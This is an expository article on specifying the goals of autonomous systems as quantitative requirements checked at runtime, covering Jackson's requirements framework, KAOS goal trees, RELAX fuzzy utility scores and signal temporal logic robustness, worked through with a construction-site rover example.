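# Specifying safe and reliable behaviour of autonomous systems as quantitative goals monitored at runtime

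## What it means to check requirements while a system runs

To monitor requirements at runtime, software and systems engineers write down what a machine must achieve, maintain or avoid, attach numbers to those requirements, and have software compare the numbers with the machine's measured state for as long as it operates. This matters most for robots, vehicles and other machines that move among people without a human operator, because nobody can list in advance every situation such a machine will meet.

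A small rover that carries tools around a construction site must reach its destination, keep at least 0.8 m from every object, and always have enough braking power to stop. The site manager would probably just say "drive safely", which a program can't check because it doesn't specify which quantity to measure, what value would be unacceptable, or over what period. "The distance to the nearest object is at least 0.8 m at all times" specifies all three, and a program can check it by reading a range sensor ten times a second and comparing each reading with 0.8 m. This requirement is narrower than "drive safely", since a rover can stay 0.8 m from everything and still startle a worker on a ladder.

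The rover is an autonomous system. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) defines autonomy as an agent's ability to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in its environment. By that standard, a thermostat or a lift is only automated, because a fixed control policy is enough for its simple goals. The rover is also a cyber-physical system, which means its software reads and drives physical parts, so a mistake in the code can make it hit a parked van.

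A requirement is a condition that the people who commission a system, or are affected by it, want to be true of the world. A goal states what the system must achieve, maintain or avoid, in a form that a program can check. The state vector is the list of measured or estimated values that describes the system and its surroundings at one moment. For the rover, it might include a speed of 1.4 m/s, a distance of 2.6 m to the nearest object and a battery charge of 71%. A trace is a sequence of state vectors recorded over time. A monitor is software or hardware that reads the trace during operation and reports whether a goal holds. This report is called the verdict, and it can be satisfied, violated, undecided or a number. Halfway through a trip, for example, the verdict on "the rover reaches its destination" is undecided because the statement is not yet true or false.

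### What has to be true for a requirement to hold

The requirement that the rover stay at least 0.8 m from objects is about the construction site, and the rover's software can only satisfy it indirectly. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) bases its account of requirements on this observation. It separates the machine (the computer and its program) from the environment, which for a lift includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. Requirements concern the environment, which the machine can affect or observe only through what the two share, such as a motor switch that the program can throw or a sensor it can read.

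Three descriptions follow. The requirement R expresses a wish about the environment. The domain assumptions D state what is true of the environment whatever the machine does. The specification S states what the machine must do at the points of contact. The engineer's job is to find an S for which

D, S ⊨ R

This means that wherever the domain assumptions are true and the machine behaves as specified, the requirement is also true. Jackson wrote E for the environment and used the derivability symbol, ⊢, but the version with D is now common. Pamela Zave, who developed the framework with Jackson, has held that only the environment matters where requirements are concerned.

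Jackson's lift is an example of the formula. The domain assumptions include that the sensor at a floor is on while the rising car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below that floor to 0.25 inch above it, and that the car coasts up another 8 inches after the motor goes off. The specification tells the machine to switch off the motor when the sensor at the requested floor comes on. The motor therefore goes off when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts 8 inches and stops 0.25 inch short. If that counts as being at the floor, the requirement follows from the specification and these two assumptions alone.

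If the brake wears until the car coasts 10 inches, the car halts 1.75 inches too high, even though the software did exactly what its specification demanded. Jackson distinguishes such failures from programming errors and attributes them to faulty requirements engineering. They are also the failures that runtime monitoring is best placed to catch. A car 1.75 inches above the floor has left the sensor's range, so the sensor comes on and then goes off again after the motor has stopped. The machine already receives this signal, which indicates that the coasting assumption no longer holds.

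For the same reason, the rover needs a goal about braking as well as one about distance. Suppose it drives at 2 m/s towards a stationary pallet and can slow at 2 m/s² on dry ground. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 1 m, so if the specification requires braking at 1.8 m, the rover stops 0.8 m away (ignoring any delay in the brakes). On wet clay the deceleration might drop to 1 m/s². The stopping distance doubles to 2 m, and the rover hits the pallet at about 0.6 m/s. A monitor that checks only the distance reports a violation when the gap shrinks below 0.8 m, but by then the rover is still moving at 1.4 m/s and needs another metre to stop. Monitoring the tyres' grip could have revealed the problem before the rover approached the pallet.

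Machine learning makes both D and S harder to state precisely. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, and nobody writes its specification the way someone wrote the lift's. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, study an automated braking system in which a learned detector looks for pedestrians and a conventional controller applies the brakes. They used a driving simulator to vary the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing, and searched for cases where the car failed to brake correctly. They found failures with children, who look small to the camera, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. Each case is an alternative set of domain assumptions D′, still within the conditions the car is supposed to handle, for which D′, S ⊭ R.

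The engineers can then change the system (by retraining the detector, say), restate the requirement, or make the domain assumptions narrower and more explicit. The extreme fog example suggests that the assumptions about the environment needed tighter limits. Here, engineers use the formula more to locate the fault than to prove a theorem. But if they narrow D so that the guarantee becomes "the car brakes for pedestrians, except in extreme fog", it protects a pedestrian only if something on board detects the fog.

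### What tests and proofs leave open

Before deployment, engineers have two main ways to gain confidence in a system. They can prove properties of a model of the system, for instance by model checking, in which a program explores every possible execution of the model. A proof covers all of the model's executions, but it may not hold for the real system if the model wrongly assumes, say, dry ground or fresh brakes. Engineers can also test the real system, or a simulation of it, in a selection of situations. Testing the real system doesn't depend on such a model, but it covers only the situations somebody thought to try.

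This may be good enough for a lift, but Sifakis and Harel argue that it is not enough for autonomous systems. Open environments are too complex for the model-based methods that worked in aerospace and rail, and the usual alternative, training one large network to turn sensor input into driving commands, has no rigorous method of validation. Manufacturers also change critical software through over-the-air updates, contrary to standard engineering practice, so the vehicle on the road may differ from the one that was tested. Sifakis and Harel see a trend away from getting everything right at design time and towards assurance at runtime. They still hold that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to judge a whole system.

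A monitor examines only the execution under way. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), present the technique as a lightweight complement to model checking, particularly useful for black-box systems and systems an observer can see only in part. The monitor needs a goal and a trace, but it doesn't need a model of how the pedestrian detector works. This helps because nobody has a good model of the detector.

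Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2014), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, point to a less obvious advantage: many variables that are free during development have definite values once the system runs. A designer who allows for ten levels each of tyre grip, load, visibility and brake wear must consider 10,000 combinations, even before accounting for where people are on the site. At any moment during operation, the rover is in only one of them. Some properties are also easier to measure than to predict. Cheng and colleagues give the example of latency, the delay between a request and its response, which a running system can time directly.

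Runtime monitoring checks only the conditions a system meets while running. If the rover never meets a low sun on a Tuesday, that day's satisfied verdicts are no evidence that it would meet its requirements in low sun. A monitor is also limited to the quantities that someone has arranged to measure, and the sensors themselves may be wrong. A violated verdict on its own comes only after the requirement has been broken.

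Because the methods have different weaknesses, current proposals combine them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) sets out a research agenda in which verification supplies the logical form of the conditions to monitor during operation, and testing supplies counterexamples and observed failures near the edges of those conditions. The monitors then check that the system stays within an envelope of safe operation around a learned component that nobody can verify completely. The safety argument therefore depends on the envelope instead of the neural network, and the envelope is far smaller and was written by engineers. This seems sensible, as long as the quantities that define the envelope do not come from the same neural network.

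### Requirements that a running system can consult

The idea of monitoring requirements after delivery dates from the 1990s, when Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed it so that engineers could learn when a system no longer matched its surroundings. A second line of work grew out of formal verification. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu built a tool that checked single runs of Java programs against formulas of temporal logic (a logic for statements about order in time). A workshop in 2001 gave this field its name, runtime verification. The field now also covers possible future behaviour. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) uses one set of monitors to evaluate the observed history and another to check candidate continuations, so that the system can discard a predicted behaviour that would break a requirement.

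In both traditions the requirement usually stayed in a document, and only a check derived from it went into the machine. Bencomo, Whittle and colleagues (2010), in *Requirements reflection*, wanted the running system to represent the requirements themselves. The same five researchers developed the idea at more length in a research agenda, *Requirements-Aware Systems* (Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues). They based it on reflective middleware, software that keeps a live map of its own components and can rewire them by editing the map. They proposed keeping requirements in memory in a similar structure, with each goal linked to its sub-goals, the component responsible for it and the assumptions behind it. When a reading falsifies an assumption, such as that the ground is dry, the program can follow the links to find which goals depended on it. Maintenance engineers could query the same structure,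 and the researchers suspected that this might matter more than anything the software did with it.

They acknowledged that some requirements are imprecise and others are hard to measure directly. For example, a program can time each web service in a chain, but it is much harder to determine at runtime the quality that a user gets from the whole chain, over a variable network and under uneven demand.

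The structure in memory could be the goal model that the designers already have, a tree that breaks a broad goal into smaller ones until each is measurable. An AND node holds when all its sub-goals hold, and an OR node holds when at least one does. Dalpiaz, Borgida and colleagues objected in *Runtime Goal Models* that design-time goal models were not intended for this use. They describe classes of goals, while a running system produces instances. In their example of a cash machine, the design-time model contains one node for "perform a session", but there may be hundreds of sessions between start-up and shutdown. The model also lists "put in cash" as part of starting up, but nobody needs to do this when the machine is already full.

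The design-time model also doesn't specify order. In the second example, a meeting scheduler, "e-mail sent" and "response processed" are children of the same parent, and the model allows a trace in which the scheduler processes the response before it has finished sending the e-mail.

In their remedy, analysts first annotate the design-time model to show whether one sub-goal follows another, occurs one or more times, or is optional. This yields a runtime goal model. The monitoring software then builds a separate structure of goal instances from the events in the trace, and each instance has its own state: initial, running, waiting, succeeded or failed. For the rover, "keep 0.8 m from objects" would be one node at design time but might have forty instances by noon, one per encounter, each with a beginning, an end and an outcome. Asking what share of encounters succeeded last month, or whether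 failures are rising, makes sense only over instances.

Dalpiaz and colleagues work with events such as "started" and "succeeded", but the rover's trace consists of measured values. A program therefore has to derive the events first, for instance by marking the start of an encounter when an object comes within 3 m. Dalpiaz and colleagues also leave out goals that a system can partly meet. Others handle those with utility functions, which are formulas that turn a state vector into a score from 0 to 1.

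### From verdict to response

Engineers of self-adaptive systems commonly arrange checking and response as a loop of four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that draw on a shared store of knowledge. Suppose a truck throws up dust in front of the rover. The monitoring step writes the latest readings into the state vector. The analysis step evaluates the goal model against that vector and finds that the camera can no longer detect people reliably. The planning step selects a lower top speed and a wider berth around objects, and the execution step sets those two parameters in the rover's motion software. When the dust settles, the same loop restores the old values. This works only if changes in the machine update the model in memory and changes to the model alter the machine, a two-way link that Cheng and colleagues call a causal connection. The running example in *ROSA*, a software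 framework for self-adaptive robots, follows a similar pattern. An underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines activates a recovery function when a thruster fails and changes its search altitude when the visibility of the water changes.

Designers of any such scheme have to decide what to measure. The rover's 0.8 m is the distance to whatever its range sensor detects, which may not include a thin cable. They also have to decide how to score the measurement, for example whether 0.79 m for a twentieth of a second is a violation, a near miss or sensor noise, and whether the answer should depend on how long the reading lasts, a condition that signal temporal logic can express. They have to decide when the rover should act, since on wet clay a response that begins at 0.8 m is too late, while one that begins at 5 m may keep the rover from ever crossing a busy site. And someone has to decide what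 the scores prove. A summer of satisfied verdicts is limited evidence for a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, because the rover collected them on one site, in one season, with software that may have changed since.

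## Turning a broad goal into a measurable score

KAOS, a goal-modelling method that Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues developed in the 1990s, has rules for splitting a goal like "drive safely" into parts that can each be measured or controlled by a single component. Every KAOS goal begins with a keyword. *Achieve* means that a condition must eventually become true, *Maintain* means that it must stay true, and *Avoid* means that it must never become true.

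### Splitting a goal until one component can meet it

Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, modelled the London Ambulance Service, where a major system failure had led to an inquiry. Their top goal is that an ambulance reaches the scene within 14 minutes of the first urgent call. They split it in two: within three minutes the service must mobilise an ambulance that is less than 11 minutes away, and that ambulance must then reach the scene. This is an AND refinement, because the parent goal needs both parts. The split is complete if the subgoals G₁ and G₂, together with the domain assumptions D, guarantee the parent goal G:

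D, G₁, G₂ ⊨ G

This is Jackson's formula with subgoals in place of the specification, and analysts have to check it at every split in the tree. In the ambulance case, D must include the assumption that journeys take the time dispatchers expect. If roadworks turn an 11-minute journey into a 15-minute one, the service can mobilise the right ambulance in time and the ambulance can arrive, but the parent goal still fails.

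An OR refinement lists alternative ways to meet a goal, any one of which is enough. For example, a dispatcher can send the order to the crew by radio or through a data terminal in the vehicle. Designers often pick one alternative before they build anything, but an adaptive system can keep both and switch between them. *Applying Evolutionary Computation Techniques to Address Environmental Uncertainty in Dynamically Adaptive Systems* (Ramirez, 2013) models a car that can work out its speed from wheel sensors or GPS.

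The splitting stops at leaf goals, each of which one agent can meet alone. An agent in KAOS is any active component, such as a person, a device or a program. When a leaf goal is assigned to a person or device that the software doesn't control, analysts call it an expectation, since the software can't make it true. Measurement often needs this kind of split too. The car's software can't observe speed directly, so Ramirez makes the wheel sensor responsible for measuring rotation and the navigation computer responsible for converting rotation into speed, using the wheel's diameter. If the tyre wears down, the computed speed is slightly wrong even though both components are working correctly.

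For the construction-site rover, part of the tree might look like this:

- Maintain safe navigation (AND)
  - Maintain a distance of at least 0.8 m to every object (range sensor, motion planner)
  - Maintain enough braking power to stop (AND)
    - Maintain a tyre friction of 2 newtons (friction sensor)
    - Maintain a tyre pressure of 221 kilopascals (pressure sensor)

### Events that defeat a goal

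First drafts of goals tend to be too hopeful. An obstacle is a condition that prevents a goal from holding. In the ambulance model, a crew may press the wrong button on its terminal, or drive off in a vehicle that nobody allocated to it. To search for obstacles systematically, an analyst takes a leaf goal, negates it, and works out what could make the negation true, splitting the answers with AND and OR until it is possible to judge how likely each one is. If O₁ to Oₙ are all the obstacles to a goal G, then ruling them all out guarantees the goal:

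¬O₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Oₙ ⊨ G

Such a list is hard to complete because, as Ramirez acknowledges, it can cover only what the analyst knows about the domain.

Analysts resolve an obstacle by adding a goal that applies when the obstacle occurs. For the rover in the truck's dust, the added goal is to keep to the lower speed and wider berth. The monitor then checks that either the obstacle is absent or the added goal holds.

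A resolving goal can be met while the parent goal still fails. Suppose an ambulance breaks down on the way to a patient, and the resolving goal is that the dispatchers notice and send another. Letier and van Lamsweerde give the response time in this case as twice the ordinary one plus the time it takes to notice. If an ordinary response takes eight minutes and noticing takes two, the patient waits 18 minutes, and the service misses its 14-minute goal even though it sent another ambulance.

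Backups also protect less than they appear to in the diagram if one fault can disable them all. Letier and van Lamsweerde found such a flaw in their own design for a mine's pump controller, where the same water sensor started the pump and raised the alarm if the pump failed. Ramirez found another with a program called Loki, which simulates many combinations of faults and keeps those that produce behaviour unlike anything it has already recorded. In one run, the simulated car had a noisy GPS, a failed camera and two failed distance sensors. It misjudged its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead, hit that vehicle and left its lane. While trying to return to the lane, the car hit the vehicle repeatedly and eventually pushed it off the road. The goal model included two ways to estimate speed, but Ramirez concluded that this was not enough when faults could affect both.

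### From sensor readings to a score

Once every leaf refers to a measurable quantity, a program can evaluate the tree. Each goal gets a utility function

u = f(v), with 0 ≤ u ≤ 1

where v is the state vector and u is the score. For a strict goal, f has only two values. The rover's distance goal scores 1 when the nearest object is at least 0.8 m away and 0 otherwise, so 0.79 m and 0.05 m get the same score. A graded function also has values in between, which lets the software distinguish a slightly soft tyre from a flat one.

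The scores then pass up the tree. Under the most common convention, which comes from Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy logic, an AND node takes the lowest score among its subgoals and an OR node takes the highest:

u(AND) = min(u₁, …, uₙ)
u(OR) = max(u₁, …, uₙ)

If every leaf scores 0 or 1, these rules give the same results as ordinary logic. If leaves can also score between 0 and 1, so can the root, and the engineers choose a threshold, often 0.5, that a score must reach to count as "yes".

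The minimum isn't the only choice for AND nodes. Ramirez multiplies the scores instead, so two subgoals at 0.7 give 0.49 and fail a threshold of 0.5 that they would pass under the minimum rule. Multiplication takes account of several small shortfalls at once, but it makes the result depend on how finely somebody happened to split the goal. Ten subgoals at 0.95 multiply to about 0.60, while two give 0.90. The minimum doesn't have this problem, but it ignores everything except the worst subgoal. (Weighted sums are a third option, and they let a good score on one goal offset a bad score on another.)

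### Meeting a goal "as close as possible"

The pressure goal in the rover's tree is an example of why engineers want graded scores. If "221 kilopascals" means exactly 221, the goal fails almost all the time, because neither tyres nor gauges are that steady. RELAX, a requirements language that Jon Whittle and colleagues designed, lets an engineer write that the pressure should be AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO 221. The operators correspond to a few simple shapes:

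| Operator | Score |
|---|---|
| AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO a target | 1 at the target, falling to 0 at a limit on either side |
| AS FEW AS POSSIBLE, AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE | 1 up to a target, falling to 0 at an upper limit |
| AS MANY AS POSSIBLE, AS LATE AS POSSIBLE | 0 at a lower limit, rising to 1 at a target |

The engineer also records which property of the environment matters (ENV), which sensors monitor it (MON), and how to calculate it from their readings (REL). For a network's operating cost, for instance, the sensors report each link's price and whether the link is active, and the relation adds up the prices of the active links.

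Fuzzy logic gives the score its formal meaning. It allows a statement such as "the pressure is close to 221" to be true to a degree, whereas in ordinary logic the statement is either true or false. A score of 0.95 means that the reading is very near the target. It is not a probability, so it doesn't mean that the tyre has a 95% chance of being fine.

Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compared strict and relaxed goal models for an autonomous rover. The braking goal shows the difference. Its friction subgoal has a target of 2 newtons (N) and a tolerance of 0.5 N below that. Its pressure subgoal has a target of 221 kilopascals (kPa) and a tolerance of 14 kPa either way. For a friction reading F between 1.5 and 2 N, and a pressure reading P between 207 and 235 kPa, the scores are

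u(friction) = (F − 1.5) / 0.5
u(pressure) = 1 − |P − 221| / 14

Friction above 2 N scores 1, and readings beyond the tolerances score 0. In the example, both readings are slightly off target. The strict goals both score 0, so the braking goal fails and the rover has to respond, for instance by calling a human supervisor. The relaxed goals score 0.799 and 0.95 for the same readings, which implies a friction of about 1.9 N and a pressure 0.7 kPa away from the target. The braking goal takes the lower score, 0.799, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the rover continues.

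Fuzzy logic adds little to the yes-or-no answer, though. The minimum of two scores reaches 0.5 exactly when both scores do, which happens when friction is at least 1.75 N and pressure is between 214 and 228 kPa. Two strict goals with those limits would always give the same answer. But the score also measures how much tolerance remains. A drop from 0.95 to 0.6 over a morning is a reason to look at the tyres, even though the verdict hasn't changed.

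### Goals that must stay strict

An engineer who uses RELAX first sorts the goals into invariants, which must always hold, and goals that the system can leave unmet for a while. Only the second kind can be relaxed. Ramirez applied this to a data-mirroring network, which copies data to many servers so that the failure of one doesn't destroy the data. "The data remain available" is an invariant, because a mirroring network that loses data has no purpose, and so is "costs stay within the budget". But the network can tolerate a temporary split into disconnected parts, so Ramirez relaxed the goal of having no partitions to "AS FEW network partitions AS POSSIBLE".

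By this standard the rover's 0.8 m limit should stay strict, since the people it protects may be standing at 0.7 m. Braking power is harder to classify. It matters mainly because the rover needs it to keep its distance, and a goal like this is easy to regard as one that can be missed slightly.

Suppose the friction reading is proportional to the rover's deceleration, and 2 N corresponds to the 2 m/s² it reaches on dry ground. If the rover brakes from 2 m/s at 1.8 m from a pallet, it needs 1 m to stop at that reading, which leaves exactly the required 0.8 m. At 1.9 N, the reading in the example, it needs 1.05 m and stops 0.75 m away. At 1.75 N, the lowest reading that passes the braking goal, it needs 1.14 m and stops 0.66 m away. At both of these lower readings, the rover meets the braking goal but fails the distance goal.

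The relaxation is harmless only if something else changes with it. The rover could start braking at 1.95 m, or limit its speed to 1.87 m/s, from which it can still stop in 1 m at 1.75 N. Because the slack in a leaf goal can't be judged in isolation, the engineers have to repeat the check they made when they split the goal, with each leaf at the worst value they will accept, and see whether every invariant above it still follows.

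There is still a reasonable case for some tolerance, because a supervisor who gets a call whenever a gauge flickers by 0.7 kPa will soon stop answering. But a single allowance of 0.5 N doesn't distinguish gauge noise from a real loss of grip. The tolerance for noise should be based on the gauge's known error, and the tolerance for a loss of grip should be based on the stopping distance.

### Deriving the functions from the goal model

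Writing a utility function for every goal by hand is slow, and it is easy to miss some. *Automatic Derivation of Utility Functions for Monitoring Software Requirements* (Ramirez and Cheng, 2011) proposed generating them automatically. Ramirez's dissertation describes a tool for this called Athena, which fills in templates and uses no evolutionary search, despite the dissertation's title.

The program takes as input a KAOS goal model, in which each goal follows a fixed grammar, and the table of ENV, MON and REL entries. Starting from the leaves, it extracts the keyword, the property and the limit from the text of a goal such as "Maintain[OperationalCosts <= Budget]". It then chooses a matching template, replaces the property with the sensor readings that determine it, and passes the resulting score to the parent goal. It uses a true-or-false template for invariants and one of the fuzzy shapes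 for relaxed goals. If the property is a real number, an invariant can also have a graded score, which gives early warning alongside the true-or-false result. This seems a better use of graded scores than relaxing the invariant.

In the template for *Maintain* goals, once the condition has been false, the function returns false for the rest of the run. This matches the literal meaning of "always", but a rover that passes 0.79 m from a post at nine in the morning would then have a failed distance goal all day. Separate goal instances, as Dalpiaz and colleagues proposed, would confine the failure to one encounter.

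Ramirez tested the functions on a simulated network of 25 servers with 300 possible links, which had to distribute 150 data items in 300 time steps. In 30 runs without faults, both invariants held throughout. The score for fast distribution fell from 1 to about 0.38 as the network became congested, which matched a rise in delivery times. Ramirez then ran 30 simulations in which servers and links failed, messages disappeared and sensors misreported. The data-availability goal held throughout in only 19, and in one simulation the network exceeded its budget after replacing failed links with more expensive ones.

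These results show that different functions respond to different faults, which helps with diagnosis. They are weaker evidence that the scores are the right ones, because Ramirez compared the scores with other measurements from the same simulation, and the experiments didn't include functions hand-written by an expert.

A second test used a simulated car with adaptive cruise control, for which Athena derived 11 functions. As the car approached a slower vehicle, the graded score for safe distance fell while the strict verdict stayed true, and the car slowed down in time. When Ramirez added noise to the sensors, the strict verdict turned false and the car crashed shortly afterwards. The strict verdict alone couldn't show whether the car had come too close or hit something, but the graded score dropped to zero, which indicated a collision.

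One of the templates shows what can go wrong when a general formula takes the place of knowledge about the domain. To score how close a measured value x is to its target c, Athena uses

u = 1 − min(|x − c| / x, 1)

Ramirez applies this to the goal of driving at a safe speed when an obstacle is ahead. If the safe speed is 50 km/h, a car doing 100 km/h scores 0.5 and a car doing 25 km/h scores 0. The formula divides by the measured value, so it penalises a car much more heavily for being too slow than for being too fast. Ramirez says engineers can refine the templates for their own domain, and they would certainly need to refine this one for this goal.

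### Goals that change during operation

All of this assumes that the goals stay the same once the system is running, but a site manager may close off an area at noon or require 1.2 m of clearance near some scaffolding. Klös, Göthel and Glesner address this problem in *Runtime management and quantitative evaluation of changing system goals* (2018). The 2017 conference version, which has the same title, presents a modular goal model that lets the system add, remove or alter goals at runtime, and an algorithm that computes how far each goal is met. The model also represents dependencies and conflicts between subgoals, which a plain AND/OR tree leaves out. Klös and colleagues argue that once goals have priorities and conflicts, an autonomous system needs more than a yes-or-no judgement to weigh benefits against drawbacks.

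A modular tree makes scores easy to update. Each node computes its score from the nodes directly below it, so changing one leaf affects only the scores on the path from that leaf to the root. In the rover's tree, a new clearance of 1.2 m changes the distance score and the score for safe navigation, but not the scores in the braking branch.

The history is harder to update. Suppose the manager decides at noon that the 1.2 m limit should have applied all morning. A stored verdict of "satisfied so far" doesn't show whether the rover complied, but the smallest distance recorded that morning does. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* addresses this problem for requirements in temporal logic, aiming to switch to the new requirement quickly while keeping the information the monitor has already gathered. For simple limits like the rover's, storing the extreme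 values alongside the verdicts adds almost no overhead.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Letier and van Lamsweerde objected to many of the scoring schemes available in 2004, including some that used fuzzy logic. For example, a score of 0.7 for an ambulance service's goal of "fast intervention" doesn't correspond to anything a person could observe at the scene of an accident. Such numbers are usually stakeholders' estimates, and there is no clear way to check them, even after the system has been in use for years.

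They instead attach quality variables to each goal. A quality variable is a quantity in the application domain, with a definition and a stated set of cases it applies to. One variable for the top ambulance goal is response time, defined for every reported incident as the time from the first report to the arrival of the first ambulance. Analysts can find these variables by looking at what a goal constrains. The goal of mobilising an ambulance yields four: whether the service mobilises one at all, whether it goes to the right place, how long mobilisation takes, and how far away the ambulance is. The service can then set a target that people can check, such as reaching 95% of incidents within 14 minutes.

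To get from subgoals to a parent goal, Letier and van Lamsweerde use equations from the domain instead of a general rule such as the minimum. For the ambulance, the equation is

response time = mobilisation time + expected journey time + delay on the way

Suppose the dispatchers take four minutes instead of three, but the ambulance they choose is only nine minutes away and meets no delay. It arrives after 13 minutes, so the top goal holds. Under the minimum rule with strict subgoals, the late mobilisation scores 0, so the top goal also scores 0. Adding the times gives the right result because time saved on the road makes up for time lost in mobilisation. The equation can also be corrected. Letier and van Lamsweerde point out that runtime monitoring can test both the estimates and the equations once the system is in service, and that a violation could prompt the system to switch to a different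 design.

The objection applies only partly to the rover's relaxed braking goal. The friction score has a physical meaning, since anyone who knows the formula can convert 0.799 back into 1.9 N. The parent goal's score is more doubtful. Taking the minimum of 0.799 and 0.95 treats a loss of 0.1 N as worse than a pressure error of 0.7 kPa. That is justified only if the two tolerances represent the same amount of danger, which the calculation does not establish. If the friction tolerance had been 2 N instead of 0.5 N, the same reading would also have scored 0.95.

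A score in metres would avoid the comparison. The braking goal exists so that the rover can stop in time, so its natural quality variable is the distance to spare, which is the gap to the nearest object minus the stopping distance minus 0.8 m. Friction affects the deceleration a in the stopping distance, v²/2a. Tyre pressure matters to the extent that it changes grip, an effect the engineers would have to measure. At 1.9 N, a rover moving at 2 m/s and 1.8 m from the pallet has minus 5 cm to spare. A supervisor can understand that figure without knowing fuzzy logic, and anyone can check it with a tape measure.

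This approach needs an equation for each split, and some goals don't have one. For "don't startle people", engineers might record the rover's speed when it passes within 2 m of a worker, and score a walking pace as 1 and 2 m/s as 0. That score is at least based on something measurable, but no formula from mechanics gives the scores for speeds in between, so the engineers would have to ask the workers.

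## Stating goals about behaviour over time

A utility function takes one state vector as its input, so it can score how fast the rover is moving near a worker at a given moment, but not whether the rover meets a goal such as "slow down within two seconds of coming close to an object". For example, the rover could be 0.9 m from a stack of bricks and moving at 0.8 m/s in two traces with the same state vector. Over the next two seconds, it could slow down in one trace and continue at 0.8 m/s in the other. Only the first trace would meet the goal, but any function of the state vector alone would give both the same score at the moment they share that state.

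Engineers can work around this by adding a timer to the state vector, which starts when the rover comes close to something and resets when it slows down. A reading above two seconds is then a violation. But they have to design a timer for every goal of this kind, and a goal with nested conditions may need several. With a temporal logic, engineers write the goal as a formula and a program tracks the timing and conditions. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) describes a method that replaces hand-designed timers by automatically turning a formula into an automaton with a clock. A learning controller receives the automaton's state along with its sensor readings.

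### Always, eventually and until

Amir Pnueli brought linear temporal logic (LTL) into system design in 1977. Its formulas describe sequences of states. The simplest ones are propositions that are true or false in each state, such as "the rover is close to an object". Engineers combine them with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and with operators for time:

- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later point.
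- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later point.
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until"): φ₂ holds at some point, and φ₁ holds at every point before that.

The KAOS keywords translate directly into temporal operators. *Maintain* is "always", *Achieve* is "eventually", and *Avoid* is "always not". The "until" operator covers goals such as keeping the tool tray locked until the rover has stopped.

The operators are most useful in combination. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, list several common patterns. GF φ means that φ keeps recurring, which suits a patrol, and FG φ means that φ eventually holds for good. The pattern G(request ⇒ F response) means that a response follows every request. The rover's goal fits this last pattern:

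G(close ⇒ F slow)

However, LTL cannot express the two-second limit. The formula holds even if the rover comes close to the bricks at noon and slows down at one o'clock. The proposition "close" also leaves out the actual distance.

Metric temporal logic (MTL) solves the first problem by attaching a time interval to each operator, so that F[0,2] means "at some point in the next two seconds". Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which also replaces the propositions with inequalities over real-valued signals. A signal is a measured quantity as it changes over time. With d for distance in metres and v for speed in metres per second, the goal becomes

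G(d < 1.0 ⇒ F[0,2] v ≤ 0.5)

Writing the formula forces decisions that the English sentence left open, such as whether the rover must stay slow. As written, a single instant at 0.5 m/s is enough. A later paper by Maler and Nickovic gives a stricter example from electronics, in which a signal must fall below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300. The rover's equivalent would be F[0,2] G[0,3] v ≤ 0.5, which requires it to stay slow for three seconds.

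Whoever writes the formula must also decide when the two seconds begin. The formula starts a new deadline every moment the rover is closer than 1.0 m, so a rover that works beside a wall for an hour must be slow at least once in any two seconds. If the site manager meant only the moment of arrival, the left side should be "closer than 1.0 m now, but not just before". The same ambiguity arises when programs translate English into STL. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) therefore aims to preserve an ambiguity in the original sentence when translating it.

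### The syntax of STL and the definition of robustness

A short grammar generates every STL formula:

φ ::= f(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U_I φ₂

Here x is the state vector, f is a function that maps x to a number, and I is a time interval. The inequality f(x) ≥ 0 is a predicate, so "d ≥ 0.8" becomes the predicate d − 0.8 ≥ 0. The other operators are abbreviations. For example, φ₁ ⇒ φ₂ stands for "not φ₁, or φ₂", F_I φ stands for "true U_I φ", and G_I φ stands for ¬F_I ¬φ.

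A formula is either true or false of a trace, so the verdict alone does not show how close the result was. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gives the example of two signals that must rise above 10 within two time units of falling below −10. Both meet the requirement, but one does so by such a small margin that a little added noise makes it fail. The paper defines a signal's robustness as the size of the disturbance it can tolerate before the verdict changes.

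In practice, programs estimate this number by working through the formula piece by piece. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, give the rules for STL. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t, they amount to

ρ(f(x) ≥ 0, t) = f(x(t))
ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
ρ(φ₁ ∧ φ₂, t) = min(ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t))
ρ(φ₁ ∨ φ₂, t) = max(ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t))
ρ(G_I φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ in t + I
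ρ(F_I φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ in t + I

For "φ₁ until φ₂", the program checks each moment t′ in the interval at which φ₂ might hold. At each t′, it takes the lower of φ₂'s robustness at t′ and φ₁'s lowest robustness before t′. It keeps the highest of these values over all t′.

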